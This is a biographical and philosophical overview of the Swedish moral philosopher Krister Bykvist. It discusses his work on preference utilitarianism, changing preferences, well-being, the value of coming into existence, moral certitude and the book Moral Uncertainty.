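# Krister Bykvist: a professional biography

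## The Uppsala doctorate on preferences that change

Krister Bykvist is a Swedish moral philosopher, Professor of Practical Philosophy at Stockholm University and a Research Fellow and Research Leader at the Institute for Futures Studies, also in Stockholm. Bykvist reports working mostly on uncertainty about values and norms, and on what happens when they change.

Bykvist took a doctorate at Uppsala in 1998 and later spent a year as a lecturer in philosophy at Cambridge. From 2001 to 2013 Bykvist taught at Oxford, as Tutorial Fellow of Jesus College and university lecturer, and then moved to the posts in Stockholm. The Institute for Futures Studies' page *Krister Bykvist* also lists research visits to Toronto, three Australian universities, Cambridge, Uppsala and Berlin.

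Sources date Bykvist's doctorate to either 1998 or 1999. He cites the thesis as a 1998 book in the university's series Acta Universitatis Upsaliensis, while *Avhandlingar i filosofi 1940–2000*, Uppsala University's list of its philosophy theses, has it under 1999. The earlier date is probably right, because a Swedish journal article from early 1999 refers to the thesis as recent and gives its year as 1998.

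### Preferentialism and its versions

In *Normative supervenience and consequentialism*, Bykvist (2003) defines consequentialism as the view that the values of our options' outcomes, and nothing else, determine which actions are right. Many people add that we should always choose the best outcome. Bykvist leaves out this requirement, so his definition also covers people who think a good enough outcome is sufficient. Much of the argument below depends on the words "nothing else".

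Consequentialists have to decide which outcomes are good. Hedonists judge them by pleasure. Preference utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences determine how good outcomes are, and that the value of outcomes determines what we should do. Preferentialism is the wider family of theories on which moral considerations rest entirely on preferences. The relevant preferences are intrinsic, meaning that they concern what people want for its own sake. Many preferentialists also count only what people would want if they were rational and well informed.

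All this is fairly simple as long as people's preferences stay the same. In *Changing preferences: A study in preferentialism*, Bykvist looked for a consequentialist version of preference utilitarianism that fits our intuitions about cases in which preferences change, whether over time or from one available outcome to another. Part One of the thesis sorts the candidates using two distinctions.

Suppose we want the rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. On the satisfaction version of preferentialism, the good thing is that our preference is satisfied, while on the object version it is the thing we preferred, the forest's survival. In a world where nobody cared about the forest, its survival would satisfy no one, so it would have no value on the satisfaction version. On the object version it could still be good, provided that we, in our world, want the forest to survive even in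 a world like that.

The other distinction concerns which preferences may bear on an outcome. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a concert hall. The townspeople will go on thinking concert halls waste money unless the town builds one, in which case they will come to love it. An outcome-bound theorist judges the outcome with the hall by the preferences people have in that outcome, where they love it. An outcome-transcendent theorist accepts that what we should do may also depend on how well that outcome matches preferences from outside it, such as the disapproval people would have felt if the town had not built the hall.

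### Rabinowicz against Österberg

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg, who both had Uppsala doctorates, were already arguing about whether value based on preferences lies in the satisfaction of those preferences or in their objects. Österberg defended the satisfaction version and Rabinowicz, by then at Lund, the object version. In *Värde grundat på preferens* ("Value based on preference", 1996), Rabinowicz credits Österberg with noticing the distinction first, in an unpublished paper. They set out their disagreement in a joint paper, *Value Based on Preferences* (1996).

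Rabinowicz's case starts from two pictures of the ideal utilitarian. The spectator stands back and wishes everybody well, which means wanting you to get what you want, whatever it is, but the spectator need not want it too. The participant identifies with you and adopts your preferences, and so comes to care about the forest too. Rabinowicz prefers the picture of the participant, which he finds in Hume's account of sympathy.

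Rabinowicz then argues from motivation. If someone wants to understand relativity out of curiosity, and this affects nobody else, then surely the valuable thing should be understanding relativity, since that is what the person wants. On the satisfaction version, the valuable thing is the fulfilment of the wish, which the person may not care about at all. A related argument goes back to Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and critic of hedonism. If people wanted only to have their preferences satisfied, they would have no preferences to satisfy. So the satisfaction theorist needs people to care about things like forests and physics, while denying that these things have value in themselves. Rabinowicz also thinks the object version fits better with ordinary opinion, on which many different things are good, and some of them, such as a beautiful landscape where nobody lives, are good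 without being good for anyone.

Despite these advantages, the view faces a difficulty. Rabinowicz assumes that a thing with intrinsic value has it under all circumstances, so the forest must stay valuable even in worlds where people are indifferent to it, although its value comes from preferences. He answers that we project value onto every possible world on the basis of our actual preferences. The best analogy he offers, which came from Bykvist, compares these preferences to the standard rod in Paris that once fixed the length "one metre" stands for. Had the rod been longer, people would have used the words differently, but an umbrella one metre long would not have shrunk.

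Bykvist had supplied the analogy but did not accept the view, which he had criticised in an unpublished paper, "Utilitarian Deontologies?". Rabinowicz mentions the criticism but leaves his reply for another occasion. He does answer two other Swedish critics. Sven Danielsson asked in what sense value depends on preferences if it would stay the same when preferences changed. Rabinowicz partly concedes the point, saying that we can treat value as relative to whichever set of preferences we take as the actual one, though we normally leave this unsaid. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that the object version is really a list of objective goods, combined with a theory about where their goodness comes from. Rabinowicz replies that no sharp line separates a theory of what is good from a theory of the nature of goodness.

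I would have expected a stronger reply to Tännsjö, and other readers were not persuaded either.

McNaughton and Garrard (1996) pointed out that on this view a world without any preferences could be full of value, which makes it odd to call the view utilitarian. Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, was more lenient and treated the participant as a slightly peculiar kind of utilitarian.

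### Wishes that a person no longer has

Part Two of the thesis deals with outcome-bound theories, for which past preferences are the obvious problem. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) gives a good example in *Då-För-Nu Preferenser och Preferensutilitarism*, an article that mentions Bykvist's then recent thesis but was written before Rønnow-Rasmussen had found time to read it. Anders has inherited his childhood home and doesn't mind whether he keeps it or sells it. His sister opposed selling for years. She has lately changed her mind, but her old wish was stronger than her new one, say 10 to 4. If only strength counts, Anders should keep the house even though nobody wants to keep it any longer.

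Ignoring past wishes is hard to justify. It seems they can still be satisfied, because a wish comes true when the thing wished for happens, and the sister's old wish was about what would happen now. Counting only felt satisfaction would also exclude parents' wishes for their children to do well whether or not the parents ever hear of it, which would be strange. Giving past wishes a reduced weight is no easier to justify. On the traditional view, as Rønnow-Rasmussen notes, intrinsic value depends on a thing's own nature, and being overridden by a present preference is not part of a wish's nature.

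The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit offered a partial remedy, observing that some wishes are implicitly conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to go dancing on Saturday usually wants it only if the mood lasts. If the mood passes, the wish lapses and nothing is lost. But other wishes lack this condition, as in Rønnow-Rasmussen's example of a donor who wants to keep giving to the Red Cross even if they later become selfish. Rønnow-Rasmussen concluded that preference utilitarians had yet to solve the problem.

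Bykvist concludes that excluding preferences by date lacks normative appeal and cannot be part of a consequentialist theory. One way to explain the second, less obvious charge is that a wish is past only relative to some moment. The sister's wish counted while she still held it, but a year later it doesn't. So the same complete course of events, with the house kept, has one value if we judge it then and another if we judge it now, which makes its value depend on the date of judging as well as on the outcome. This objection doesn't apply to every rule about timing. Someone could count only wishes that concern the time at which a person has them, and whether a wish is of that kind doesn't change with the date of judging. But that rule also excludes deathbed wishes, and most people would find this hard to accept.

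The thesis gives the same verdict on theories that exclude preferences whose existence depends on what the agent does. These theories have some initial appeal, because giving people a craving in order to satisfy it seems to do them little good. But if a couple are deciding whether to have a child who would live in constant pain, every wish the child would ever have depends on their decision, including the wish for the pain to stop. Excluding those wishes removes the main reason against having the child. It also makes the value of an outcome depend on the other options. If the couple could only choose between outcomes in which the child exists, the child's wishes would count again, even though nothing in the outcome itself had changed.

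Bykvist returned to the first problem in a 2003 chapter, "The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences". The American philosopher Richard Brandt had suggested that past desires make the idea of morally relevant desire satisfaction unintelligible. Bykvist argues that preference utilitarians can escape the problem without dismissing past preferences merely because they are past. The problem also arises for anyone who thinks that a happy life includes success in one's lifelong ambitions, since they have to decide what to do about ambitions that people drop halfway.

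### Preferences from outside the outcome

Part Three covers the remaining theories, which are outcome-transcendent. Bykvist argues that they have implausible implications when preferences change and that they cannot be consequentialist either. Since these theories and the object version go together, the preference utilitarian has good reason to choose the satisfaction version.

Suppose people's actual preferences determine what is valuable. If the town builds the concert hall, people love it and building was better, but if the town doesn't build, they disapprove of the hall and building would have been worse. The value of the outcome then depends on whether it comes about, so the council would have to know which option it was going to choose before it could know which was better. Bykvist (2007) raises this objection to similar theories of well-being (how good a life is for the person who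 lives it) in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*.

Rabinowicz can stop the wobble by holding on to the preferences of our own world, as with the metre. Bykvist objects to that move as well in his 2007 paper. People who never come to exist have no actual preferences to consult. And if someone had turned out very different, we would have to judge that life by the preferences of a self who never lived it. Bykvist adds that in his thesis he had found that Rabinowicz's approach has controversial implications about the nature of value.

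McNaughton and Garrard criticised the object version but were willing to call it a form of consequentialism. They seem to be right about the version with fixed preferences. Once our preferences have settled the list of goods, each outcome has one value, and that value can determine what to do. But then Tännsjö's complaint applies again, because people's preferences in the outcome no longer count unless they happen to be on the list.

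The step from the failure of outcome-transcendent theories to the satisfaction version is more open to doubt. Van Roojen (1996) suggested that an object theorist could say that the forest is valuable in worlds where people want it and worthless where they don't. Rabinowicz had ruled this out on the grounds that intrinsic value cannot vary with circumstances. Van Roojen replies that a thing may be valuable for its own sake even if its value does not depend only on its internal nature. If that is right, the object version can be outcome-bound, and the arguments of Part Three do not apply to it.

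Bykvist's 2007 paper gives this suggestion some support. In it, he attaches value to the objects of a person's attitudes but judges each life only by the attitudes the person would have while living it, and he remarks that the theory could easily take the satisfaction form instead. However, the paper is about what is good for a person, and Rabinowicz's demand that value stay constant has more force when the question is what is simply good rather than good for someone. On what is good for a person, Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, sided with the object version but granted that the two versions may never give different answers about how well off anyone is.

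## Oxford, 2001–2013: well-being, value and coming into existence

Bykvist's post at Oxford combined the fellowship at Jesus College with a CUF (Common University Fund) lecturership in philosophy. According to the University of Oxford's *Academic posts at Oxford*, people in such joint posts lecture and teach graduate students for the university, and teach undergraduates in very small groups for their college. They now hold the title of associate professor.

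During these years Bykvist also wrote an introduction for students, *Utilitarianism: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2010). He discusses how to assess a moral theory, what well-being is, how to add it up across people, and whether utilitarianism asks too much of us or permits too much. Utilitarians can't add up well-being until they know how good each life is for the person living it. In his own research, Bykvist studied two kinds of choices that make this hard to judge, those that change what we want and those that determine whether somebody exists.

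### The marriage case

Suppose you are wondering whether to marry, and you know in advance how each choice would change your preferences. If you marry, you will adopt high standards for marriage, decide that yours falls short, and prefer being unmarried. If you stay unmarried, your standards will be lower and you will prefer being married. Which life is better for you?

Bykvist represents such cases with a grid of numbers. A positive number means that you like a life as a whole, a negative number that you dislike it, and zero that you are indifferent. These numbers fit the marriage case:

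| | Attitude to the married life | Attitude to the unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay unmarried | 8 | 6 |

The unmarried life is better according to the preferences in the first row, since 0 is more than −2, but the married life is better according to those in the second row, since 8 is more than 6. So whichever you choose, you will wish you had chosen the other.

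In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what it would be prudent to do in such a case. He concludes that you should judge each life only by your attitude to it while living it, not by what you would think of it if you had chosen the other. On this view, you should ignore the 0 and the 8 and compare the −2 with the 6. You should therefore stay unmarried, even though you will then wish you had married.

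In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, Bykvist (2010) draws the same conclusion about well-being. One life can be better for you than another even if you would rank the other higher while living it. This is odd, but he accepts it mainly because the obvious alternative leads to a contradiction.

The contradiction comes from two assumptions. The first is that a life is good for you if and only if you would like it while living it. The second is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you were living. Suppose someone is choosing between a quiet life and a busy one. If they lived the quiet life, they would be indifferent to it (0) and dislike the busy one (−2). If they lived the busy life, they would like it (6) but like the quiet one even more (8). They would prefer the quiet life either way, so by the second assumption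 it is better for them. But by the first assumption the busy life is good for them and the quiet one isn't, so the quiet one can't be better.

Bykvist gives up the second assumption. Suppose you would detest both lives (−20 each) if you led the first, and love both (20 each) if you led the second. Either way, you have no preference between them. If only preferences between lives matter, the two lives are equally good for you, which is absurd, since you would hate the first if you led it and love the second if you led it. With three lives, the assumption can also produce a circle in which A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, although your preferences are consistent within each life.

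Bykvist thinks better information helps with this problem when people want to marry only if they will go on wanting it, like the person who wants to dance on Saturday if the mood lasts. If they knew they would dislike being married, they might stop wanting to marry. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred wants it whether or not they will want it later, and information about their later feelings need not change that.

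Bykvist also answers the objection that the theory leaves out regret. Suppose you stay unmarried and like your life at 6, but could have had one that you rate at 8. He says we needn't deduct anything for the life you missed, because the 6 already stands for your attitude to your whole life, including any regret you feel in it. He writes that "the absence of a good does not make a bad", so if you feel no regret, he doesn't see why missing something better should count against the life you have.

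The theory requires us to compare how much you would like one life with how much a very different version of you would like another. Bykvist points out that we often make such comparisons between people, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Baumann (2018) is more sceptical. He argues that when a big decision will shape our later standards, the options may not be comparable, and we may have no reason to choose one over the other. Even then, Bykvist's theory would settle cases like the marriage one, where you would like one life and dislike the other.

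I think a more serious worry is that, on this theory, it seems good for us to become easy to please. If a drug made people love a dull life, that life would get a high number. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes in his grid are already rational and autonomous, which presumably excludes the drug, but people also lower their standards through ordinary disappointment. He admits that he has not dealt with newly created preferences, or with attitudes that change over a lifetime. He returned to the second problem in a 2024 paper, "Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time".

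### Is it better to exist?

Bykvist's method requires each outcome to include someone whose attitudes we can consult. When a couple are deciding whether to have a child, the child does not exist in one of the outcomes and so has no attitudes there to consult.

In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist (2007) distinguishes absolute from comparative benefits, and divides harms in the same way. You get an absolute benefit if you are in a state that is good for you, and a comparative benefit if you are in a state better for you than some alternative. A lottery winner who can finally lead a rich and fulfilling life gets both. A dying patient whose treatment reduces the pain without ending it gets only a comparative benefit.

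Bykvist argues that creating people can benefit or harm them in the absolute sense but never in the comparative sense. His position falls between two views he finds too extreme. If creating people could not harm them at all, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with creating a miserable child. If it could harm and benefit them in every sense that applies to existing people, there might be no moral difference between contraception and a late abortion, though many people see one. He doesn't say how much weight each kind of benefit should have.

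The argument against comparative benefits has four premises:

1. People have no properties, and stand in no relations, in a world where they don't exist. Philosophers call this actualism.
2. Being good, bad or neutral for someone is a relation between a state of affairs and that person, and so is being better or worse for someone.
3. If one thing is better for a person than another, then the other is worse for that person. Bykvist calls this Converse.
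4. If one thing is worse for a person than another, it would still be worse for that person if it came about. This follows from a principle that Bykvist calls Accessibility.

Suppose that existing is better for Anna than never existing. By Converse, never existing is worse for her. By Accessibility, it would still be worse for her if she had never existed. But then Anna wouldn't exist, and nothing can be worse for someone who doesn't exist. So existing can't be better for Anna. By the same reasoning, it can't be worse for her either, even if her life is terrible.

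An act can also benefit or harm people who already exist without making them better or worse off than they would have been, though some people find the idea of such a benefit strange. If I have to cause you severe pain and choose to cause as little as I can, I still harm you, although you would have been no better off if I had done otherwise. The person doesn't have to exist when we act, either. Bykvist borrows a case from Parfit in which someone leaves broken glass in the woods and it later injures a child who wasn't yet born at the time.

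The Danish philosopher Nils Holtug tried to defend the comparison by giving non-existence a value of zero. Nothing good or bad happens to people who never exist, so we might say that non-existence is neutral for them, and therefore worse than a good life. John Broome objected that having no value differs from having zero value. Logic, for example, has no temperature, but it isn't colder than the ocean. Bykvist agrees, but thinks the main problem is that there is nobody for whom non-existence could be neutral. If "neutral for me" just meant "neither good nor bad for me", the number six would be neutral for me. Equality between everyone who exists and everyone who doesn't would also require everyone who exists to have a well-being of exactly zero, which would be a strange goal for egalitarians.

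Another Danish philosopher, Jesper Ryberg, accepted Accessibility but rejected Converse. He held that existence is better for a happy person than non-existence, but that non-existence isn't worse for them. Bykvist calls this as desperate as denying that if one person is taller than another, the second is shorter than the first.

Accessibility is easier to question. In conversation with Bykvist, Rabinowicz suggested imagining a guardian angel who cares only about you. If your life is horrible, the angel will prefer, for your sake, that you had never existed, which seems to show that never existing is better for you. Bykvist replies that the angel simply wants to prevent bad things from happening to you, and sometimes the only way is for you not to exist. Non-existence is then like a vaccine, which is good because it prevents illness. But nobody can enjoy not existing, so Bykvist denies that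 non-existence is a benefit.

Rabinowicz developed the idea with Gustaf Arrhenius, another Swedish philosopher, in papers from 2010 onwards. They suggest that one state of affairs is better for a person than another if we ought to prefer it for that person's sake. Since Anna exists, we can prefer her existence for her sake, and we can compare it with her never existing, which is a possible state of affairs though it didn't come about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree with Bykvist that if Anna had never existed, this would not have been worse for her. So they keep Converse and give up Accessibility.

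Accessibility is very natural in ordinary cases. If losing your job is worse for you than keeping it, losing it should still be worse for you once it has happened. But you exist either way in these cases, so we can't learn much from them about cases in which one outcome is that you never exist.

Bykvist has a further argument, though. Suppose it is wrong to do something that is worse for somebody and better for nobody, and that a couple can create either Anna or Ben, each of whom would be miserable. If they create Anna, they act wrongly, because existing is worse for her than not existing. Creating Ben would have been fine, since there is no Ben for whom it could be worse. If they create Ben, the reverse is true. Whatever the couple do, they should have done the other thing, so a theory with this result can't guide them. Defenders of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view can avoid the problem by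 judging actions only by the good and bad lives that result. But Bykvist points out that it is then unclear what the claim that existence is better or worse for people adds.

The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than they seem to. Both think that a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, and that nobody loses out by never existing. Bykvist thought that he and Rabinowicz agreed more than they disagreed.

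### Persson's merely possible people

The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson goes further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, arguing in *Inclusive Ethics* (2017) that never existing is worse even for those who never exist. Bykvist and Tim Campbell, then colleagues at the Institute for Futures Studies, reply to him in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020).

Persson relies on two premises that he calls incontestable. The first is that nothing is good or bad for a being who never exists. The second is that, for any being, having nothing be good or bad for it is worse than having a good life overall. He concludes that never existing is worse for merely possible beings than having a good life.

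Bykvist and Campbell object that the two supposed facts in the second premise can't both hold, so one can't be worse than the other. The conclusion doesn't follow either, because the premise compares facts about value, while the conclusion compares existing with not existing. They repair the argument by comparing existence and non-existence throughout. The repaired argument is valid, but it still requires that something with no value for a being can be worse for it than something good. Comparisons don't normally work this way. For example, a number isn't shorter than a giraffe, because one thing is shorter than another only if both have a height.

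They also doubt that there are any merely possible beings. Persson infers that there are such beings from the claim that some beings may begin to exist in the future. But the fact that the Pope could have two children doesn't imply that there are already, in some sense, two merely possible papal children.

Even if they were, it would be hard to say how they are related to real people. Bykvist and Campbell imagine Tommy, a child with a painful condition and an utterly miserable life. Persson wants to say that things would have been better for Tommy if he had not existed, because things would then have been neutral for a merely possible being. If that being is Tommy, then something without a body or a location could have been a flesh-and-blood child, which seems impossible. If it isn't Tommy, then what is neutral for it has no bearing on what would have been better for him.

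Persson also argues against Bykvist's alternative. Suppose our reason to create someone is just that their life would be good for them. If we don't create them, there is nobody we have failed to benefit, so the reason disappears when we ignore it. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the reason need not depend on who actually exists. It is enough that someone with a good life would exist if we acted. This seems right to me, but it is a problem for anyone attracted to the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have reason not to create unhappy people but no reason to create happy ones.

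### Good things that nobody can favour

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain what is better for a person in terms of what we ought to prefer for that person's sake. Many philosophers explain goodness in general similarly, as what it is fitting to favour. The usual objection to this fitting-attitude analysis is that it can be fitting to favour something for reasons unrelated to its value. In *No good fit*, Bykvist (2009) instead looks for good things that it is never fitting to favour.

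One of his examples is a world with happy egrets but no past, present or future believers. It seems good that the egrets are happy. Suppose that favouring something means taking pleasure in it while believing that it is the case. To favour this world, you would have to believe that there are happy egrets and that nobody ever believes anything. But if you believed that, it would be false. Favouring this world in this way would be irrational, so it can't be fitting.

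In *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* (2013), Francesco Orsi replied that we can take pleasure in contemplating the egrets without believing that we live in their world. Bykvist had anticipated this reply but thought it led to another difficulty. How strongly it is fitting to feel about something depends on how close we are to it. It is fitting to be more pleased by your own child's happiness than by the happiness of a stranger's child, but this doesn't make your child's happiness better.

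A supporter of the analysis might ask what it would be fitting to favour if we didn't know who we were, what time it was or which world was real. Bykvist objects that anyone who contemplates a world without believers must realise that it isn't the real one. Orsi answers that we don't have to forget such facts, only to treat them as irrelevant. This is a good partial answer, but he then needs to say which facts are irrelevant. If they are the ones that make no difference to how good a thing is, he has used goodness to define goodness. Bykvist published a reply to Orsi in 2015.

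None of this conflicts with Bykvist's own use of attitudes in the marriage case, where he asked which lives are good for us. One can answer that question by looking at what people like without claiming that "good" means "what people like".

At Oxford, Bykvist also began two collaborations on belief and judgement, one with Jonas Olson on moral certitude and one with Anandi Hattiangadi. Many philosophers think it is part of the nature of belief that we ought to believe what is true. In "Does Thought Imply Ought?" (2007), Bykvist and Hattiangadi argue against this with "blindspots", which are claims that can be true, but not while anyone believes them. An example is "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". If we ought to believe whatever is true, we ought to believe this claim when it is true. But once someone believes it, that person believes that it is raining, so the claim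 is false and we no longer ought to believe it. The weaker rule that we ought to believe something only if it is true avoids this problem, but it still permits us to believe falsehoods, because it implies only that we have no duty to believe them.

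## Moral uncertainty: the work with Jonas Olson, William MacAskill and Toby Ord

Most people are more confident that torture is wrong than that white lies are wrong. Bykvist and Jonas Olson, a philosopher at Stockholm University, asked what moral judgements must be if we can be more sure of some than of others. Bykvist also worked with the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord on what we should do when we are morally unsure.

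### Certitude and desire

Cognitivists think moral judgements are beliefs. Non-cognitivists think they are desire-like attitudes, so judging murder wrong is more like opposing murder than believing a fact. Expressivism, the main modern form of non-cognitivism, adds that moral words get their meaning from the attitudes they express.

In 2002 the philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that moral judgements vary in certitude (how sure we are), importance (how much weight we give the thing judged) and robustness (how well the judgement would survive new information and reflection). You might be certain that dodging a small tax is slightly wrong, but only half convinced that eating factory-farmed chicken is very wrong, and either judgement could be more or less robust. Desires have only two obvious features that could match these, strength and stability. If strength corresponds to importance and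 stability to robustness, no feature is left to correspond to certitude.

James Lenman and Michael Ridge replied that a moral judgement combines a desire with a belief. On the simplest version, a utilitarian who judges a vegetarian diet right has a general desire for actions that maximise happiness and believes the diet does so. The strength of the desire gives the importance, and the degree of belief gives the certitude.

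Bykvist and Olson criticised such views in "Expressivism and Moral Certitude" (2009), and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord repeat the criticism in a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) based partly on that paper. The utilitarian's belief is about what makes people happy, so any doubt about it is ordinary factual doubt. The simple version therefore cannot account for someone who is sure that the diet maximises happiness but still wonders whether maximising happiness is what makes actions right.

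Lenman's own version has the same problem. On his view, someone who judges that they ought not to lie wants to do what an improved self would want them to do, and believes that this self would want them not to lie. Non-cognitivists have to describe the improved self in non-moral terms, for example as clever and fully informed, because otherwise the belief would be a moral judgement. But we can be sure what such a self would want and still doubt that it is right.

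Ridge saw this problem, so he made certitude depend also on how strongly people want to do what their ideal advisor would approve of, relative to their other desires. Suppose this desire has a strength of 10 and your other desires average 5. Then you fall in love, and the average rises to 10. The relative strength of your moral desire has halved, so Ridge's theory implies that you are now less sure of your moral judgements, though you haven't reconsidered any of them. A growing craving for ice cream would have a similar effect. Ridge could use absolute strength instead, but then depression, which weakens desires generally, would make people less sure that murder is wrong. Another problem is that certitude runs from 0 to 1, whereas desires seem to have no maximum strength.

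### "Being for"

Andrew Sepielli tried to supply the missing feature with an attitude that Mark Schroeder had called "being for". Schroeder introduced it to explain why we can't consistently judge murder both wrong and not wrong. If the first judgement is disapproval and the second is tolerance, it isn't obvious why they conflict. Schroeder places the conflict in what we are for, since the first judgement is being for blaming people for murder and the second is being for not blaming them.

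Sepielli identified certitude with how strongly we are for blaming someone, and importance with how much blame we are for. On his account, someone who is strongly for mildly blaming tax dodgers is sure that tax dodging is a minor wrong, while someone who is weakly for harshly blaming people who eat chicken suspects that eating chicken is a major wrong.

In *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2012) accept that the being-for account separates certitude from importance, but deny that being for measures certitude. Someone who becomes listless may care less about praising charity work without doubting that it is right. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but oppose blaming murderers, because blame does more harm than good. And if a demon threatened to torture your family unless you were for praising some practice, you would have a reason to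 be for praising it that was unrelated to whether it was right.

They also ask how we could compare a belief with an attitude of being for, as we seem to do when we say we are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. Schroeder had suggested that to believe something is to be for proceeding as if it were true. That would allow the comparison, but it would extend the earlier problems to ordinary beliefs, so listlessness could make us less sure of arithmetic.

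Sepielli needed a maximum degree of "being for", and he took one from probability theory, where nothing is more probable than that something or other will happen. By analogy, you must be fully for blaming-or-not-blaming someone for an act. So if you are fairly sure, but not certain, that an act is wrong, you must be more strongly for blaming-or-not-blaming than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson compare this to being more in favour of being happy or not happy than of being happy.

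This seems to me to be their best objection. The same pattern is harmless for beliefs, since we should be more certain that it will either rain or not rain than that it will rain. It becomes absurd only for attitudes that are supposed to move us to act, because nothing we do could affect whether we either blame or don't blame.

### Ridge changes his mind

The Swedish philosophers John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder offered two explanations of moral doubt in 2016. The first treats it as similar to our hesitation over whether a man with thinning hair is bald. According to the second, people who accept a clear moral standard but still feel unsure mistake their attitude for a belief about the facts, and then wonder whether that belief might be false. In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017), Bykvist and Olson argue that the first explanation fails for the same reason as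 earlier accounts and that the second has unacceptable implications.

Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, also rejects the comparison with baldness, because people agonise over whether they must give all their money to charity, but nobody agonises over whether to call a man bald. He gives up his earlier theory too, partly because of the example about falling in love. He adds that, on that theory, meeting your ideal advisor and finding his appearance magnificent would make you surer of all your moral judgements.

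Ridge now thinks that expressivists were wrong to look for a third feature inside the judgement. On his account, how sure we are of something shows in what we would risk on it. Someone who thinks that God punishes liars if lying is wrong, but lies anyway, is in effect betting that lying isn't wrong. For people without such beliefs, we can ask what they would risk if they cared about doing the right thing, whatever it turned out to be. Ridge argues that quasi-realists, who are expressivists trying to make sense of ordinary talk about moral truth and belief, can accept this account just as cognitivists can.

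Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, reply that the account faces severe difficulties that cognitivists avoid. Ridge concedes that cognitivists have one advantage. If moral judgements are beliefs, whatever explains degrees of confidence in other beliefs also explains degrees of moral confidence, while quasi-realists have to show that the explanation applies to their account too. His defence also assumes that quasi-realists can solve their other problems, including the one about negation. So even if it succeeds, it shows only that certitude doesn't add a new problem.

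### The book with MacAskill and Ord

*Moral Uncertainty* was the second modern book on how to make decisions under moral uncertainty. According to its acknowledgements, most of the chapters draw on MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis, which cited unpublished work by Ord. The chapter on non-cognitivism comes from Bykvist's papers with Olson. Part of the opening chapter draws on two other papers by Bykvist, one on environmental ethics and one called "How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away with it".

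The book has an example in which knowingly doing wrong seems sensible, though that title makes it sound like a paradox. Susan, a doctor, has to choose between three drugs, and she thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters and that it doesn't. Giving drug A is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Giving drug C is extremely wrong if it doesn't matter and permissible if it does. Giving drug B is slightly wrong in both cases. Susan is therefore certain that giving drug B is wrong, yet it seems the right choice for someone in her position. The book calls such a choice "appropriate", meaning that a rational and morally conscientious person with her beliefs would make it.

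The default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports choosing an option. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option A, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by our credence in that theory (our degree of belief, from 0 to 1), and add up the results:

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Suppose you have a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is fine and worth +1, and a credence of 0.4 that it is seriously wrong and worth −10. Abstaining is worth 0 either way. Eating meat then has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so you should abstain, even though you think eating it is probably fine.

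Rosenqvist's review, *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty* (2024), gives a similar example. His neighbours wanted to kill some friendly rats. Even if they were 99.9% certain that rats have no moral standing, he argues, killing one would be comparable to running a 0.1% risk of killing a creature that has moral standing. They would never have put down poison that had a 0.1% chance of killing a child.

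The main alternative rule is to follow the theory you find most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that this makes too much depend on how we count theories. Suppose you have 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival theory. You then notice that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and give each 30%. The rival is now the theory you find most likely, although you are no less confident in utilitarianism than before.

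Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two theories as one if you are certain that they will never conflict in any choice you face. The book's counterexample is Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to the worse-off. Those 98 theories differ from each other only in rare cases, but that is enough for them to count separately. Under the rule, Tracy would have to do as utilitarianism requires, even though she is 98% sure that the worse-off should get extra weight.

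Choosing the option most likely to be right would solve the counting problem, but it would still ignore how much is at stake, so it would also favour eating the meat. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in the book that we should take stakes into account just as we do when we are unsure of ordinary facts. Suppose Sophie thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

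One objection is that the rule demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give away much of their income, and it is hard to be certain that he is wrong. If giving is permissible either way, and not giving might be seriously wrong, we should apparently always give. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if Singer is wrong, we may have better reason to spend the money on ourselves or our families, so whether we should give depends on how likely we think he is to be right. They estimate, very roughly, that someone with at least 10% credence in his view should give, and someone with less than 1% needn't.

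### When theories only rank options

The formula needs numbers, and some theories don't supply them. On Kant's theory, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it probably makes no sense to ask which gap is bigger. Other theories have gaps of definite sizes, but we can't compare the sizes from one theory to another. The book's main claim is that the right rule depends on how much information the theories supply:

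| What the theories supply | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sizes of differences, comparable between theories | Maximise expected choiceworthiness |
| Sizes of differences, not comparable between theories | Put the theories on an equal footing by their variance, then maximise |
| Rankings only | Use the Borda rule |

The Borda rule comes from voting theory, with moral theories in place of voters and credences in place of numbers of votes. An option's score under each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We then multiply each score by the credence in that theory and add up the results.

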